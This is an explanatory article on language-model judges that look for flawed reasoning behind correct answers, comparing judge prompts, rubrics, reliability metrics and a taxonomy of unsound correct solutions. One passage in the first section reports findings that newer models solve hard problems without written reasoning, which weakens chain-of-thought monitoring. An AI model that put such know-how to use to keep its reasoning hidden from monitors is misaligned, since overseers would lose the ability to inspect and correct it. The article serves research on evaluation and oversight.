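# Language-model judges that look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers, and how reliable they are

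## Grading the answer and grading the reasoning

Large language models (LLMs) usually write out their working before they answer a hard question. Sometimes the answer is right but the working does not support it. To find such cases, researchers prompt a second language model to read the working and flag any flaws. They use the verdicts to evaluate and train models, so it matters how often the verdicts are correct.

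A model asked to simplify 16/64 might cancel the 6 in the numerator with the 6 in the denominator and answer 1/4. The answer is correct, since dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1 and 4, but the method is invalid. Cancelling works only for a factor of the whole numerator and the whole denominator, and the 6 here is just a digit that stands for six units in 16 and six tens in 64. The same method would reduce 13/32 to 1/2, which is wrong because 13/32 is about 0.41. A grader who compares 1/4 with the answer key accepts the 16/64 solution, while a grader who reads the cancelling step rejects it.

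Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, give the exact condition under which the trick works. If the numerator has the digits a and b and the denominator has the digits b and c, striking out b gives the right value only when (10a + b)c = a(10b + c). Both sides equal 64 for 16/64, but for 13/32 they are 26 and 32. Of the 360 fractions of this form that are less than one and have no zero digit, only four meet the condition: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The method is therefore almost always wrong, but you can't tell that from the answer 1/4.

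Human readers can overlook the flaw too. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story about Haim Shapira, who was teaching probability to engineering students. Shapira reduced 16/64 to 1/4 on the board by cancelling the sixes, and no student commented for more than a minute and a half.

### Two ways of grading

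A model's reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the steps it writes before or with its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other, and a trace at least looks like such a sequence. Outcome grading checks only whether the final answer is correct, normally by comparing it with a reference answer accepted as correct. Process grading checks whether the written steps are sound, regardless of the final answer.

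An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's response. In a typical study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges physics questions with solutions in numbered steps. Each judge had to report whether the solution contained an error, which step was the first wrong one, and how confident it was. The judge gets its standard of correctness from the prompt, whereas a process reward model learns its standard in training. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a process reward model as a function that takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs the probability that the current step is correct.

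Outcome grading cannot distinguish a valid argument from a lucky one because it uses only the final answer. Two responses that end in 1/4 get the same mark, even if one got there by wrongly cancelling digits in a fraction. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a reward formula in which the end of the response earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and everything before the end earns 0. Training with such a formula rewards a lucky solution as much as a valid one. Grading more questions helps somewhat, since a model that always cancelled digits would soon fail. But the resulting score describes the model's performance across many questions and is not a reason to trust any single response.

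Outcome grading became standard anyway, mainly because a program can compare two numbers and nobody has to annotate the steps. Process grading by people requires specialists, and Yeadon and colleagues had the resources for physicists to annotate only 174 of their 237 solutions. Using a model as the grader reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, estimate that scoring about ten solutions to a single problem one step at a time, with about twenty steps each, would take some 200 calls to the judge.

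Grading the final answer is also more objective. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators graded the same 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning trace contained an error. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether step-by-step grading will carry over from mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, to fields such as medicine and law.

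As early as 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential study of process grading, that the main weakness of final-answer checking is that it accepts correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning. They added that their test set of competition problems arguably exaggerated this weakness, and that it may be less severe in other domains.

### Four combinations and one ambiguous phrase

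An answer can match the reference or differ from it, and the reasoning can be sound or flawed.

| Final answer | Written reasoning | Outcome grading | Process grading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | Sound | Accepts | Accepts | 16/64 = 1/4, by dividing both numbers by 16 |
| Matches the reference | Flawed | Accepts | Rejects | 16/64 = 1/4, by cancelling the sixes |
| Differs from the reference | Flawed | Rejects | Rejects | 13/32 = 1/2, by cancelling the threes |
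| Differs from the reference | Sound | Rejects | Accepts | A valid derivation compared with a faulty reference answer |

Valid steps from true premises cannot end in a false answer, but the last row still occurs because reference answers are sometimes wrong or arbitrary. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and judged the reference answer incorrect or unphysical in 16. Another question, on metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it would lose the mark for a reason unrelated to its reasoning.

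Most of the research on LLM judges discussed here concerns the second row, which is usually called a "false positive". The name is confusing because it can mean either a real flaw that a check missed or a reported flaw that doesn't exist. Mang and colleagues, who list the 16/64 trick among their examples, use it for a correct answer with unsound reasoning, where "positive" means that the response passed the answer check. Yeadon and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of sound traces that a judge flags, where "positive" means that the judge reported an error.

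An unsound correct solution is a response with a correct final answer and a flaw in its written reasoning. A false alarm occurs when a judge flags sound reasoning, and a miss occurs when it passes flawed reasoning. Outcome grading always accepts an unsound correct solution, but the solution counts as a miss only if the judge also passes it.

### Measuring a judge

Researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust more, usually from human experts. Suppose an expert reads 100 traces and finds 20 flawed and 80 sound, and a judge then grades the same traces.

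| Expert's label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 12 | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of flawed traces that the judge flags, here 12/20 = 0.60. Specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes, here 72/80 = 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, here 0.75. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

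Judge and expert agree on 12 + 72 = 84 traces. That figure flatters the judge, because most traces are sound and two graders who both pass most of them will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The expert calls 20% of the traces flawed and the judge flags 20%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would reject a trace 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would accept it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that could be achieved beyond chance:

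kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most when a judge gives almost every trace the same verdict. A judge that passed all 100 traces would agree with the expert 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.5.

Kappa also depends on how common flaws are, which makes it hard to compare across studies. If only 5% of the traces were flawed, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a kappa of about 0.29, and roughly three of every four flags would be false alarms, compared with two in five in the table. Sensitivity and specificity do not change just because flaws are rarer, but calculating them requires treating the expert's labels as correct, while kappa is calculated without treating either grader as the standard.

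Sensitivity alone can be badly misleading. A DeepSeek model, one of the eight judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested, caught 97% of the flawed traces, more than any other judge. But it flagged almost everything, passing only 8% of the sound traces. Its balanced accuracy was 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Even balanced accuracy can be high when a judge misses every unsound correct solution. The 237 traces in that study comprised 130 with a correct answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 unsound correct solutions. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how a mechanical check would score if it read no reasoning and flagged a trace exactly when its answer differed from the reference. It would flag all 83 wrong answers but none of the 24 unsound correct solutions, so its sensitivity would be 83/107, or 0.78. Its specificity would be 1 and its balanced accuracy 0.888,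 higher than any of the eight judges scored without the reference answer. The same counts give it a kappa of about 0.79. A high score on a mixed set of traces is therefore weak evidence that a judge can check reasoning, unless the study also reports sensitivity for the traces with correct answers.

### The text and the computation behind it

A judge grades a model's written steps, which, as Yeadon and colleagues note from earlier research, may not faithfully reflect the numerical operations that produced the answer. A model can write a tidy derivation for an answer it reached in some other way, or a garbled one when its computation was sound. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the written steps to predict how the model will handle the next problem, but hardly at all to someone who wants to rely on a proof, since the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model produced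 it.

Mang and colleagues made a small model answer competition problems without writing out any reasoning, and collected its 64 most probable final answers. Across four sets of problems, the correct answer was among these candidates for 33% to 73% of the questions. Allowing 64 candidates makes a match easier, but in one set, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 blind guesses would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time. The model evidently had some access to the answers without writing out any steps.

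Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese technology news story about the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

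An outside test from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, also supports this. It estimated that the longest tasks the model can do without written reasoning probably take humans 15 to 40 minutes, with wide uncertainty. The testers also inserted the numbers from 1 to 500 into the prompts for competition mathematics questions, still allowing no written working. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%, although the numbers were mathematically irrelevant to the questions. When a model answers without written reasoning, a judge has no steps to read and can grade only the answer.

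## What the judge is told to look for

Even when a model writes out its steps, the verdict depends on how the judge's prompt defines flawed reasoning. Researchers define it differently, so two judges can disagree about the same solution even though both followed their instructions correctly.

*Reject Only Critical Tokens* (Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of one such prompt, the "Reasoning Soundness Check". The judge, Google's Gemini-Flash-Light, read solutions to grade-school word problems, all with correct final answers. The researchers were working on speeding up text generation, and they used the judge's verdicts to correct the training labels of a small classifier.

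### The Reasoning Soundness Check, part by part

The prompt begins by describing the judge as an expert evaluator who specializes in finding flawed reasoning. The judge must read the whole response and decide whether it contains logical errors, even if the final answer is correct. It must call the reasoning flawed if anything in it fits one of five categories.

The table illustrates the categories with invented solutions to a small problem. Mia buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Each solution reaches the correct answer, 8 dollars, but fits a different category.

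| Category in the prompt | What the judge should flag | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect intermediate steps | A wrong calculation or inference that the solver later ignores or silently fixes | "4 × 3 = 13. 20 − 12 = 8." |
| Logical fallacies | A leap of logic, or reasoning that does not lead to the conclusion, where the result matches by coincidence | "20 ÷ 4 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8." |
| Self-correction | A wrong statement followed by its correction, with or without a phrase such as "Wait" | "4 × 3 = 7. Wait, I added. 4 × 3 = 12, and 20 − 12 = 8." |
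| Unnecessary or redundant steps | A step that contributes nothing to the answer | "4 × 3 = 12, and 20 − 12 = 8. The note is worth 2,000 cents." |
| Other reasoning flaws | Any other faulty logic that casts doubt on the process | "She gets 8 dollars because 8 dollars is the change." |

The prompt lists redundant steps as a flaw on the grounds that they indicate "a confused or inefficient thought process". The last category is open-ended. It lets the judge report flaws that the researchers did not foresee, but it sets no limit on what the judge may object to.

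Three worked examples follow. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The solver first says the ball costs 10 cents, notices that the difference would then be only 90 cents, sets up an equation and gets the correct answer of 5 cents. The sample verdict is "flawed", although the sample analysis describes the algebra as correct.

In the second example, a bakery has five boxes of 12 donuts and sells three boxes. The solver subtracts three from five and multiplies the remaining two boxes by 12. The sample analysis describes this reasoning as sound, logical, direct and efficient. In the third example, a recipe needs 2 cups of flour for 12 cookies, and the question is how much flour 36 cookies need. The solver correctly triples the flour but also mentions that the oven should be preheated to 350°F, and the sample verdict is "flawed" because of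 that remark.

Both of the flawed examples therefore contain a complete and valid derivation. None of the three examples shows what most people would call flawed reasoning: an unsupported leap (a step that does not follow from what was given or established before it), a coincidence, or an uncorrected error. A judge that relies heavily on the examples could look mainly for untidiness.

After the examples, the prompt gives the question, the reference answer and the response. The judge then writes a short analysis followed by a decision, where "true" means flawed. The order may matter because a language model writes its output from beginning to end, so this judge has to work through the response before it gives a verdict. Yeadon and colleagues asked their judges for the verdict first and a one-sentence reason last. A reason in that position can only justify a verdict the model has already given,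 unless the model reasoned about the solution before starting its output.

The "logical fallacies" category covers both coincidental correctness and leaps in the argument, which can occur separately. A solver who writes "20 ÷ 4 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8" shows every calculation but uses the wrong method for the question, so the answer is correct by coincidence, as when cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. A solver who writes only "the change is 8 dollars" skips the argument, but the answer is not a coincidence if the solver did the subtraction mentally. The output does not include the category, so anyone who wants to count leaps and coincidences separately has to read the analyses.

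The judge flags a response if it finds even one flaw of any kind. It cannot mark a flaw as minor, so a stray remark about cents gets the same verdict as a lucky guess. This makes the share of flagged responses hard to interpret. If the judge flagged 30% of a model's correct answers, the model might often be guessing, or it might often digress.

The prompt tells the judge to flag more than the paper's main text suggests. In the main text, Ziashahabi and colleagues describe the judge's task as assessing soundness by "flagging leaps or contradictions". They give self-correction as one reason for the check, but mention redundant steps only in the prompt, which is in an appendix. They report no comparison between the judge's verdicts and those of human graders, so the paper doesn't show how often the judge was right, even by the prompt's standard.

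### A prompt that excuses corrected errors

Mang and colleagues wrote a detection prompt with a similar aim but a different standard, and they did compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, receives a mathematics problem, the reference answer and a solution presented as a student's. It has to look for errors, logical flaws or imprecise points in the method. If it finds any, it must name the type and explain why the student still got the correct answer.

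Errors that the student corrects do not count. The prompt gives the example "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" and treats such slips as part of the thinking that precedes the correct method. Similarly, *InT* (2026) includes a prompt for finding the first "critical error" in a solution, which must disrupt the current line of reasoning and must not be corrected or disputed in a later step.

Mang and colleagues list six types of error, each with typical symptoms and possible reasons why the answer is still correct:

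- **Inductive overgeneralization:** the solver tests a few small values and then declares a general rule or a unique solution.
- **Outcome irrelevance:** the answer does not depend on the error, as when a solver gets a sign wrong but the question asks only for the absolute value. Two errors that cancel out also belong here.
- **Neglected operational preconditions:** the solver takes a step that is valid only under some condition without checking the condition, such as dividing by a variable that might be zero.
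- **Unverified assumptions:** the solver assumes something convenient, for example that a function is linear, and it happens to be true.
- **Numerical coincidence:** an invalid method gives the right number. In one of the prompt's examples, a solver calculates a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The problem asks for the sum of the numerator and the denominator, which is 29 in both cases.
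- **Miracle steps:** the correct result appears after steps that do not lead to it. For example, a solver gets x = −827 from a wrong equation and then writes x = 73, the correct value, on the next line.

The judge answers yes or no and lists the error types by number, so coincidences and miracle steps can be counted separately. Asking the judge to explain the correct answer might also discourage careless accusations, because it has to connect the alleged error to the result. But a model can invent an explanation as easily as an error. The request also makes sense only if the judge treats the final answer as correct.

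The two prompts would lead to opposite verdicts on a solution that works out Mia's change with a slip: "4 × 3 = 7. Wait, I added. 4 × 3 = 12, and 20 − 12 = 8." Under the Reasoning Soundness Check, this is self-correction and closely resembles the bat-and-ball example, so a judge following that prompt should answer "true", meaning flawed. Under the prompt by Mang and colleagues, the slip matches the exempted pattern and the remaining calculations are correct, so a judge following that prompt should answer that there are no errors.

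Yeadon and colleagues used a third standard, under which the judge looks for the first false statement. A false statement counts even if the solver later corrects it or it has no bearing on the answer. Irrelevant but true statements, omitted derivations, and plausible claims without full justification do not count. A solver may also try an approach and abandon it, as long as they make no false statements along the way.

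The next table applies all three standards to the five solutions about the pens. The verdicts follow the written rules, and an actual judge may decide differently.

| Solution | Ziashahabi and colleagues | Mang and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected slip ("4 × 3 = 13") | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Coincidence ("20 ÷ 4 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8") | Flag | Flag | Unclear |
| Corrected slip ("4 × 3 = 7. Wait") | Flag | Pass | Flag |
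| Redundant remark about cents | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Circular argument | Flag | Flag | Probably pass |

A rule about false statements may not catch this error, because it is true that 20 ÷ 4 = 5, that 5 + 3 = 8 and that the change is 8 dollars. Only the unstated claim that this is how to calculate change is false. A judge that applies the rule literally could pass the solution, although most teachers would not.

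The Reasoning Soundness Check flags all five, but it is not stricter in every respect. Suppose a problem asks for the positive solution of x² = 5x, and the solver divides both sides by x without mentioning that x is not zero. Mang and colleagues list this omission as an error. The Reasoning Soundness Check has only general categories that would cover it, and Yeadon and colleagues would let it pass because nothing in the solution is false.

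### One verdict or a label for every step

Ziashahabi et al. and Mang et al. both ask the judge for one verdict on the whole response. Other researchers have the judge label each step. The judge in *ChainPrune* (2026) receives one step at a time, with up to three steps on either side, and labels that step as valid, faulty, redundant, or invalid reflection, which means a failed attempt at correction.

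*SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the judge five labels to consider in a fixed order. "Reversion" means that the solver abandons a correct step. "Error" covers only mistakes that the solver does not explicitly correct. "Redundant" steps restate something already established, "mechanical" steps do routine work such as arithmetic, and all other steps are "useful". Both schemes label redundancy separately, so a researcher can measure it without counting it as an error.

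Step labels still have to be combined if someone wants a verdict on the whole solution. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) does this with probabilities. For each step, an evaluator estimates the probability that the step is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but not useful) or negative (wrong). The two scores for a step are then:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

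redundancy = p(neutral)

A solution's validity score is that of its least valid step, and its redundancy score is that of its most redundant step. Suppose the evaluator gives the remark about cents probabilities of 0.04, 0.90 and 0.06. The remark's validity is then 0.94 and its redundancy 0.90. If the other steps are clearly correct and useful, the whole solution gets the same two scores, which correctly mark it as valid but padded. A redundant step therefore doesn't give the whole solution a low validity score, though a single invalid step still does.

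A judge that assesses each step separately needs a rule for steps that build on earlier mistakes. The step-level prompt in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tells the judge to assume that all previous steps are correct. If a solver writes "4 × 3 = 13" and then "20 − 13 = 7", the judge should flag only the first step, because the second follows correctly from it.

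Yeadon and colleagues tried showing the judge one new step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and counted a flag on any step against the whole solution. They point out that the risk of a false alarm then grows with the length of the solution. For instance, a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, would reject about a third of sound solutions with 20 steps (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

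### Yes or no, or a score

A score lets the judge distinguish a small slip from a worthless argument. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had models grade solutions from 0 to 3, with six worked examples. The grade depends more on the reasoning than on the answer. In one example, solvers must find how many students in a class of 24 are doing homework when half are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. A solver who reasons correctly but miscalculates in the last line, answering 2 instead of 4, gets a grade of 2. A solver who reaches the correct answer but jumbles the steps gets a grade of 1.

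But a score still needs a cutoff. When Sun and colleagues calculated how often the models were right, they treated a 3 as "sound" and any lower score, whether a 2 or a 0, as "flawed".

The meaning of a middle score also depends on the prompt. A prompt in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) tells the judge to score solutions and proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for those that are generally correct but omit some details or contain minor errors. A terse but valid proof and a complete proof with a small mistake would both get 0.5. *PRMBench* (2025) avoids mixing validity with redundancy by asking for a separate score for each, from −1 to +1, at every step.

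### General categories or a rubric for each problem

The prompts by Ziashahabi and colleagues and by Mang and colleagues use the same categories for every problem. A rubric instead lists things to check in solutions to one problem. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 write rubrics of at most eight items each for about 16,000 problems. For each problem, they gave the model the reference answer and several solutions marked as correct or incorrect. SUGGEST items describe steps that a good solution should contain, PITFALL items describe likely mistakes, BONUS items describe especially clever approaches, and an ANSWER item gives the correct result.

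In one of their problems, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the solver has to find xy + 1/(xy). The rubric recommends three steps: multiply the two equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and conclude that the value is 10. The listed pitfall is an error in the expansion, especially forgetting the 2, which would give an answer of 12. The bonus is for finding the value without solving for x and y individually.

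A second model then judges the solution against the rubric. For each item, it reports whether the item is satisfied and the number of the step the item relates to, using 0 for the whole solution and −1 if no step is relevant. A pitfall counts as "satisfied" if the solver made the mistake.

This turns an open-ended search for flaws into a series of narrow questions, which Mang and colleagues, who also built a rubric-based grader, argue are much easier for a judge. However, the judge has nowhere to report a flaw that is not in the rubric. A rubric can also penalize a valid solution that takes another route. For example, someone could solve the two equations for x and y, substitute the values and correctly get 10 without ever multiplying the equations. A judge that applied the rubric literally would mark at least the first two recommended steps as missing.

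Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favor the reasoning patterns of the model that wrote them. They tried to limit this by giving that model several independent solutions to compare. Mang and colleagues instead prohibit criteria that apply to only one method. In their rubric-writing prompt, they also ban vague terms such as "rigor" and ask for actions a grader can observe, such as correctly writing down the distance formula.

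The rubric items can also be wrong. Xie and colleagues had another model, Gemini-3-Flash, check 51,583 of them, and it judged 2% invalid. Human experts can write the criteria instead, but they have to do it for every problem. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the judge receives a reference solution and a marking scheme for the specific problem, with a maximum of 7 points, and is warned that other solutions may be equally valid.

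### Showing or hiding the reference answer

A judge given the reference answer can tell whether the conclusion is correct without solving the problem, but it may check the conclusion instead of the argument. The Reasoning Soundness Check includes the answer "for your reference" and gives no further guidance on using it. Sun and colleagues do not give their judge the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues compared several ways of telling the judge about the answer. In one version, the judge did not see the answer and had to rely on the problem and the physics. In another, it saw a proposed answer that might be right or wrong, and was told not to treat agreement with it as evidence of sound reasoning. In a third, it was told that the answer was correct, but that a solution could reach it despite an earlier false step. They also tried showing the judge the answer only after it had given a verdict, then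 letting it revise that verdict.

A judge may still see the reference answer when it isn't listed as an input. The rubric-based judge prompt by Xie and colleagues has no field for the answer, but in the problem about x and y, the third recommended step reveals it by saying to conclude that the value is 10.

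## Unsupported leaps and answers that are right by coincidence

A complaint that a step "doesn't follow" can mean three things. An invalid leap is a step that the earlier lines do not support. An omitted justification is a true step that the earlier lines do support, but the solver does not show how. Coincidental correctness occurs when an invalid method happens to give the right number, as when a solver cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

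Suppose a solver checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for every whole number. The conclusion is true, but the step is an invalid leap because three cases do not establish a rule. By the same reasoning, n² + n + 41 would always be prime. It is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41 × 41. A solver who just writes "n² + n is even" has omitted a justification, which the reader can supply by noting that n² + n = n(n + 1) and that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

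To tell these two solvers apart, a judge has to look at the reason each one gave. Checking whether the claim is provable doesn't help, because both solvers make the same claim. If a solver gave no reason, the judge has to decide how much a reader should be expected to fill in, which depends on the reader and the problem.

A more objective test for coincidental correctness is to apply the same method to different numbers. Mang and colleagues analyse a solution to a problem in which a point goes through six rounds of a process. Each round reflects the point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. The solver should have undone 18 operations but mistook each operation for a whole round and undid only six. The answer, (−7, −1), was still correct, because six operations make two rounds, and two rounds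 return any point to where it was, so undoing two rounds has the same effect as undoing six. With four rounds, the same method would give (−7, 3), but the correct answer would still be (−7, −1).

### Dividing by x, and assuming a triangle is equilateral

Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero may or may not be a flaw, depending on the equation. Suppose x² + 1 = 3x and the solver has to find x + 1/x. Dividing both sides by x gives 3 in one line. Here x cannot be zero, because that would turn the equation into 1 = 0, so the division is valid and the solver has only omitted a justification.

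Suppose the question asks for the largest solution of x² = 5x. Dividing by x gives x = 5, which is correct, but the step is invalid because it discards the solution x = 0. If the question had asked for the smallest solution, the same step would have led to a wrong answer.

Both solvers write "divide both sides by x", so a judge that reacts to the wording will treat them alike. The detection prompt by Mang and colleagues does the same, and it counts a missing check as an error even when the problem rules out zero, for instance because the equation contains log x.

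GPT-5 was asked how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Annotators marked its solution as flawed because it ignored the case of a zero denominator while simplifying. Mang and colleagues do not specify the denominator, so it is unclear how serious the omission was. It would be harmless if the denominator were a, b or ab, since a and b are positive. It would be a serious problem if the denominator were b − 2a, which is zero at the only solution, a = 1/2 and b = 1.

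In the other hard case, a solver is asked for the largest possible area of a triangle with a perimeter of 12 and assumes that the triangle is equilateral. Its sides are then 4 and its area is 4√3, or about 6.9. This answer is correct because the triangle with the largest area is equilateral.

Nothing is missing if the solver cites the theorem that the equilateral triangle has the largest area. If the solver gives no reason, a reader who knows Heron's formula can supply one. The square of the area is 6(6 − a)(6 − b)(6 − c), and three positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

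But if the solver argues that the triangle must be equilateral because the problem is symmetric in its three sides, the argument is invalid. The expression x² + y² is also symmetric in x and y, yet when x and y are non-negative and add up to 10, it reaches its largest value, 100, when one of them is 10 and the other is 0. At x = y = 5 it is only 50.

Whether the leap is acceptable also depends on the task. Most graders would probably let the solver assume the theorem if the question asks only for the area, but if it asks for a proof that the equilateral triangle is the largest, the omitted justification is the entire solution.

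### Is a missing step a flaw?

Researchers give different answers. Yeadon and colleagues, who do not count omitted derivations, still count a false step that follows one.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, treat a missing essential step as a flaw. Their Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset consists of solutions they deliberately damaged while keeping the correct answer. They deleted an essential step from some of these solutions, and they count a grader as wrong for giving one of them full marks. Human graders scored close to chance on these cases. They may have filled the gap without noticing it, or noticed it and not considered it a flaw.

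*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position, counting a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), which studies reasoning about documents, accepts any claim that can be validly deduced from the documents, even if the model doesn't write out the deduction. It does flag an "overreaching claim", a conclusion stronger than the premises support, such as treating something possible as certain.

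A collection of 60 toy vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks. A solver writes, "Let t be the number of trucks, so there are 2t cars. There are 20 trucks." The solver has left out the equation t + 2t = 60. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, the solution passes because every statement in it is true. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, it fails if the equation is an essential step, which it probably is. Zheng and colleagues would leave the decision to the annotator.

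These differences affect every estimate of how common correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning are. A researcher who counts omitted steps as flaws will find more unsound solutions in the same set, and a model that writes tersely will look worse than one that writes out every step.

### Six types and their frequency

Mang and colleagues built the most detailed classification of unsound correct solutions in four stages. They collected four responses to each of 170 problems from four mathematics problem sets (AIME2024, MATH500, AMC2023 and OlympiadBench), for a total of 680. Gemini-2.5-Pro then reviewed the responses, reported errors, explained how flawed reasoning had still produced a correct answer, and condensed its reports into a preliminary classification.

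Four annotators, all PhD students with substantial training in mathematics, checked each response. If they found it unsound, they assigned it to a type on the list or labelled it "Other" and explained why. The researchers used those explanations to revise the list. They also discarded five problems, one because it required a diagram and four because the annotators could not solve them or were unsure how to interpret the solution.

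The annotators could depart from the model's categories by choosing "Other". But they started from a list that a language model had written and were allowed to consult language models while they worked, so their labels are not fully independent of what such models tend to detect.

The counts below are for Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers had trained by rewarding correct final answers. The last column compares the six types with the distinctions above.

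| Type | Count | Example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without a check, when the solution is x = 2 | Omitted justification or invalid leap |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | Coincidental correctness |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Testing n² + n for three values | Invalid leap |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused steps | Invalid leap |
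| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | Omitted justification or invalid leap |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | Error that does not affect the answer |

The counts add up to 131. Neglected preconditions and unverified assumptions account for 52 (40%), and the only flaw in some of those 52 solutions may be an omission. Numerical coincidences, which best fit the popular idea of a right answer reached by a wrong method, make up 17%.

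A single response can contain several types of flawed reasoning. In one example from Mang and colleagues, a model had to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it (a miracle step). It checked the equation only for n = 1 (inductive overgeneralization). While arguing that no other pair works, it treated applying f twice as squaring, which was wrong but did not change the answer (outcome irrelevance).

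The miracle step is arguably the least serious of these. Mathematicians often guess a solution and then verify it, and a verified guess needs no derivation. Here, one line verifies the guess for every n, since both sides equal n + 1. But the problem asks for all pairs, and the model never proved that there are no others, which is the difficult part.

### Where the right answer comes from

When a model makes a miracle step, it must have obtained the correct value from somewhere other than its written steps. To investigate, Mang and colleagues checked whether the correct answer was among the 64 most probable answers that their small model gives without written reasoning. It was among them 83% of the time for problems with miracle steps, and 63% of the time for problems with other types of unsound correct solution.

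They consider memorization a likely contributor. The model may have seen the problem and its answer in its training data, and it may recall the answer but not the derivation. They also discuss three other explanations and find each of them insufficient:

- **The problems are easy.** The model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems in a single attempt, even when it writes out its reasoning.
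- **The answers are easy to guess.** On AIME2024, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On OlympiadBench they can be expressions, intervals or functions, yet the correct answer was among the 64 candidates about as often.
- **The model approximates.** The candidates are spread over wide ranges that differ between problems, which suggests that the model has some knowledge of the problem and is not guessing blindly.

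The reply about guessing is weaker than it looks, because an OlympiadBench question can have a simple answer even though infinitely many answers are possible. The sample answers in the paper include 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x. These are natural guesses, so a list of 64 could contain the correct one fairly often.

The published candidates also give some support to the idea that the model approximated its answer. In one AIME question, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and the task is to count the stack sizes up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. The answer is 809. The model's candidates included 1012, 1350, 675, 506, 404 and 1518, which are very close to 1/2, 2/3, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 3/4 of 2024. The second player wins for two out of every five stack sizes, and 2/5 of 2024 is 809.6. The model could therefore have reached 809 by assuming some repeating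 pattern and trying simple fractions, although it may also have memorized the answer.

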